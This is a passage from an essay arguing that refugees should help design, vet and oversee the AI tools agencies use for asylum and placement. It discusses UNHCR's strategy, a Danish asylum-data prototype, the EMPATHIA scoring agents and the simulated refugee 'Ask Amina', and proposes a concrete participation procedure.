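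UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has made the broadest promise. Its AI strategy (UNHCR, 2025) says the agency will ensure that displaced and stateless people co-design its AI initiatives, and calls for impact assessments in which they take part. Hovig Etyemezian, who heads the agency's innovation service, told an interviewer in GZERO's *AI innovations that tackle the global refugee crisis* that "we design solutions with people". But the strategy assigns oversight to boards and working groups drawn from the agency's own managers and experts, and mentions no refugee members. It doesn't explain whose view would prevail if refugees and managers disagreed.

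UNHCR is using AI to look for irregularities in registration, aid and resettlement data, partly to catch people who misrepresent their needs. This project would be a good test of the promise to involve refugees in design. Refugees have an interest in stopping fraud because it takes aid from others, and they know innocent reasons for an odd record, such as two families sharing a telephone. If UNHCR invited them to co-design only its information chatbots, they would have no say over the tool most likely to harm them.

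AI may also give UNHCR staff more time to listen to refugees. UNHCR (2026) reports that a tool called SHAPE helped draft its strategy for Bangladesh. A protection officer who worked there said this freed hours to sit with refugees and test the agency's assumptions. The article doesn't give an example of an assumption that those conversations overturned.

### What asylum records leave out

Refugees can also help decide whether a dataset is fit to use. *Confronting Asylum Decision-making through Prototyping Sensemaking of Data and Participation* (Nielsen, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this in Denmark. The researchers began with public case summaries from the Danish Refugee Appeals Board, which hears appeals against the immigration service's refusals. They used software to extract each case's outcome and facts such as nationality, gender, religion and political involvement,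 then trained several programs to predict the outcome from every combination of these facts.

Accuracy ranged from 43% to 82%, and the best result used only nationality, gender and religion. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the board refuses appeals. If it had refused four out of five of these appeals, a program that predicted refusal every time would have been right 80% of the time. The researchers also found that nobody whose country of origin was unknown won an appeal between 2003 and 2020. They note that the board doesn't publish every case and that the summaries leave much out.

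The researchers proposed using a prototype to show these patterns to the people involved. Its purpose would be to prompt discussion about how data enter a decision, rather than to serve as an early version of a product. As a starting point, the researchers drew up an overview of the Danish asylum procedure. They wanted to involve the appeals board, the Danish Refugee Council, the organisation Refugees Welcome and asylum seekers. Together, these people would look for "counter data", meaning facts that nobody currently records, such as that an interpreter spoke the wrong dialect.

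The prototype was still in development when the paper came out, so the paper contains findings about the records but none from participants. The idea is still sound, because a stateless applicant may be able to explain why his file lists no country, which no analysis of the file could reveal. If officials turned out to have treated a blank field as a sign of dishonesty, the group would have a good reason not to train any software on those decisions.

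### A procedure an agency could follow

None of these projects gave refugees influence at every stage, but an agency could combine their better features with the network's advice. For a placement tool, the procedure might look like this:

1. Begin before signing a contract. Ask refugees what goes wrong with placement now, and let them suggest remedies other than software.
2. Recruit beyond the usual spokespeople. Draw names by lot from people whom the agency has already placed, and reserve seats for small groups and for people who can't read. With a lottery alone, a group that makes up 5% of refugees would have nobody on a panel of 24 about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴).
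3. Provide interpreters, childcare and preparation in plain language, and pay participants as experts. The network asks for two to three months' notice of international meetings because of visas. A local panel needs less, but people with jobs still need warning.
4. Keep participation apart from anyone's case. An independent organisation should hold the names, and officials who decide claims or placements should not see who took part or what they said.
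5. Agree in writing what the panel can reject. It might be able to stop the launch unless the minister overrules it and gives parliament the reasons.
6. Publish each recommendation with the agency's response. Let participants check the account of what they said, and let them publish a dissent.
7. Keep a panel in place after the launch, with access to error rates and complaints. Agree beforehand which results would trigger a review or a shutdown.

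Paying participants would cost little compared with the system's projected value. If 24 people met for ten four-hour sessions at €40 an hour, their pay would come to €38,400. Interpreters for six languages at €60 an hour would add €14,400. The total, about €53,000, is 1% of the €5.3 million a year that GeoMatch's developers projected the system would be worth. These rates are illustrative, and the total excludes staff time.

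It is harder to ensure that taking part does not harm people's own claims. The Global Refugee-led Network wants governments to assure representatives and their families that they will be safe from detention and deportation, and organisers to explain the remaining risks. Such an assurance protects people less where a later government can withdraw it. An agency should therefore let people contribute anonymously through the independent organisation, and leave public roles to those with secure status who want them.

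The meetings need some structure, since few people can redesign a scoring formula from scratch. The design of *AMINA* (2026), an AI assistant for nonprofits that serve immigrants, began with interviews about people's difficulties, followed by a co-design session. Participants mapped what they expected from the assistant, made up profiles of people it might serve, and worked out possible features. For placement, a panel could decide where ten invented families should live and then compare its choices with the software's. Disagreements would show which rules to discuss.

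Step 6 guards against omissions like those in the British interview summaries. UNHCR is developing a tool to transcribe, translate and analyse focus groups with refugees. A summary of forty conversations could easily omit one woman's comment that the reception centre's night staff frightened her. Participants who can read or hear the summary have a chance to notice what is missing.

Reviews after launch work better if refugees help choose what the agency measures. Guidance from the Global Compact on Refugees (2024) suggests that refugees jointly define the follow-up to governments' pledges, including concrete indicators. An agency would probably choose to measure employment after a year, and refugees might add how many people have moved away or how many see a relative every week.

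### Software that stands in for refugees

Language models offer a tempting shortcut, since software can produce a refugee's supposed needs in minutes without interpreters or childcare. Barhdadi, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *EMPATHIA*, built a system that recommends a host country and takes account of more than employment. Three AI agents based on the language model LLaMA-3 each give every country a score from 1 to 10, with reasons. One considers emotional needs, one culture and one ethics. A checking program looks for inconsistency and bias, and can send a score back for revision. The system then computes

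total = 0.3 × emotional + 0.4 × cultural + 0.3 × ethical

and recommends the country with the highest total.

The researchers ran the system on 6,359 profiles from a UN dataset on Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, with five possible destination countries. One profile belongs to a 36-year-old woman from South Sudan who used to run a farming business and supports a household of 13. For the United States, the agents gave scores of 7, 8 and 6, for a weighted total of 7.1, and the system recommended farming programmes there, though she may never want to farm again. The emotional agent's text describes her dependants as a source of stress but also of "powerful motivation". The researchers list 23 facts that the profiles consistently contain, such as age, schooling and disability, but the list does not include where the person wants to live.

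The headline result, 87.4%, is the share of assessments on which the scoring agents and the checking program agreed, so it measures the software's consistency with itself. The team also compared 500 assessments with the judgements of human experts and found agreement of 87% to 92%. The team did not consult the refugees concerned in either test. Barhdadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap by listing the involvement of broader refugee communities as future work. They present the agents as tools, not substitutes for human decision makers.

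The weights deserve more attention than the agreement rates. Suppose country P scores 9 for emotional needs, 6 for culture and 7 for ethics, while country Q scores 7, 8 and 7. Q wins by 7.4 to 7.2. If the emotional and cultural weights were swapped, to 40% and 30%, P would win by 7.5 to 7.3. The paper gives culture the most weight because language, religion and existing communities matter so much in daily life. That is reasonable for many people, but a woman who fled her own community might want to live far from it. Refugees could each set their own weights, or agree on one set for everyone.

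Another project, described in *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), tested "Ask Amina", a simulated refugee in Chad's Metche camp (unrelated to the nonprofit assistant of the same name). A language model answers questions as Amina, using material that other AI agents collected. When a reporter asked how she was, the avatar replied that camp life was tough "but we're staying strong", according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*. UNU-CPR, the United Nations University research centre behind the project, says such characters might help humanitarian organisations train staff and understand communities, but it doesn't propose them as a ready solution.

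A simulation like this could help staff practise interviews or find confusing questions before using them. It can't replace asking refugees, because its answers come from what other people have already written. Re:Match's interviewers only learned that many participants had the wrong idea of small towns by asking them. A well-informed model could have ranked the towns sensibly without revealing this misunderstanding. Amina also has no claim at stake and can't complain afterwards, so an agency can ignore her without consequence.

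### Cover, representation and trauma

An agency can use participation as cover for a decision it has already made. Ben Green's warning about human oversight applies here, because an agency might answer criticism of a harmful tool by pointing to the refugees who attended its workshop. The Global Refugee-led Network says token participation makes people think they have done enough, which makes it harder to ask for more. It helps if the agency publishes its responses to refugees' input, because outsiders can then see whether it ever changed its mind. If the agency won't discuss whether to build the tool, refugee groups may do better to refuse the invitation and criticise the tool from outside.

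Officials also object that the refugees who come forward are not typical. They are often right, because people with time, confidence and a shared language find it easier to attend. The network replies that nobody can represent all refugees, and that institutions have used the demand for typical refugees to push refugee-led groups aside instead of making room for more of them. Agencies can also use a panel to discover and explain problems, and a survey of several hundred refugees to find out how common those problems are. A panel of 24 people shouldn't settle how much relatives matter to 35,000 people without such a survey.

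Taking part may burden refugees, and asking for stories of persecution can traumatise them again, as the network warns. But most design questions don't require such stories. A person can say that a form is confusing without explaining why she fled. Participants in the British study *Security at the Border?* (2026) feared that confusion or a technical error during screening could damage their asylum claims, which is useful for designers to know and doesn't depend on the details of anyone's past. The researchers suggest videos and picture guides to the procedure, which they say refugees should help to develop further. Agencies should let people decline or leave without giving a reason, but shouldn't decide for them that they are too fragile to be asked.

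### People who haven't arrived, and people who vote

The refugees whom a system will affect most may still be in their own countries. Refugees who have already settled can speak for them to some extent, because they remember what they didn't know on arrival. Re:Match took this approach when people already in Germany helped to choose criteria for people still in Poland. But a panel of Syrians and Eritreans in 2026 may not foresee the needs of whoever arrives in 2029. An agency can limit this problem by replacing a third of the panel with recent arrivals every year, and by making the rules expire unless a new panel has reviewed them.

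Voters have a competing claim, since elected governments are supposed to set policy and taxpayers fund the reception system. Their claim is strongest over how many refugees to admit, how much to spend and how to share arrivals among regions. It is weaker over which family goes to which town when the number of places is fixed, although whether refugees find work still affects tax revenue and the towns have interests too. Hardly any voters have an opinion on how to combine a couple's chances of finding work into one score, so an agency that leaves that choice to developers isn't carrying out voters' wishes either.

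Pittaluga and Sharifi cite scholars who think democracies must represent non-citizens whose lives depend on their decisions. Giving a refugee panel a veto that parliament can publicly overrule would do this while leaving the final decision to elected representatives. Such a veto suits decisions about where to place refugees better than decisions about refugee status, where applicants have an interest in an easier test. A panel shouldn't set the standard of proof, but its members could still show that a summarising tool misreads the way people from their country describe an arrest. The agency should have to fix such errors before using the tool.
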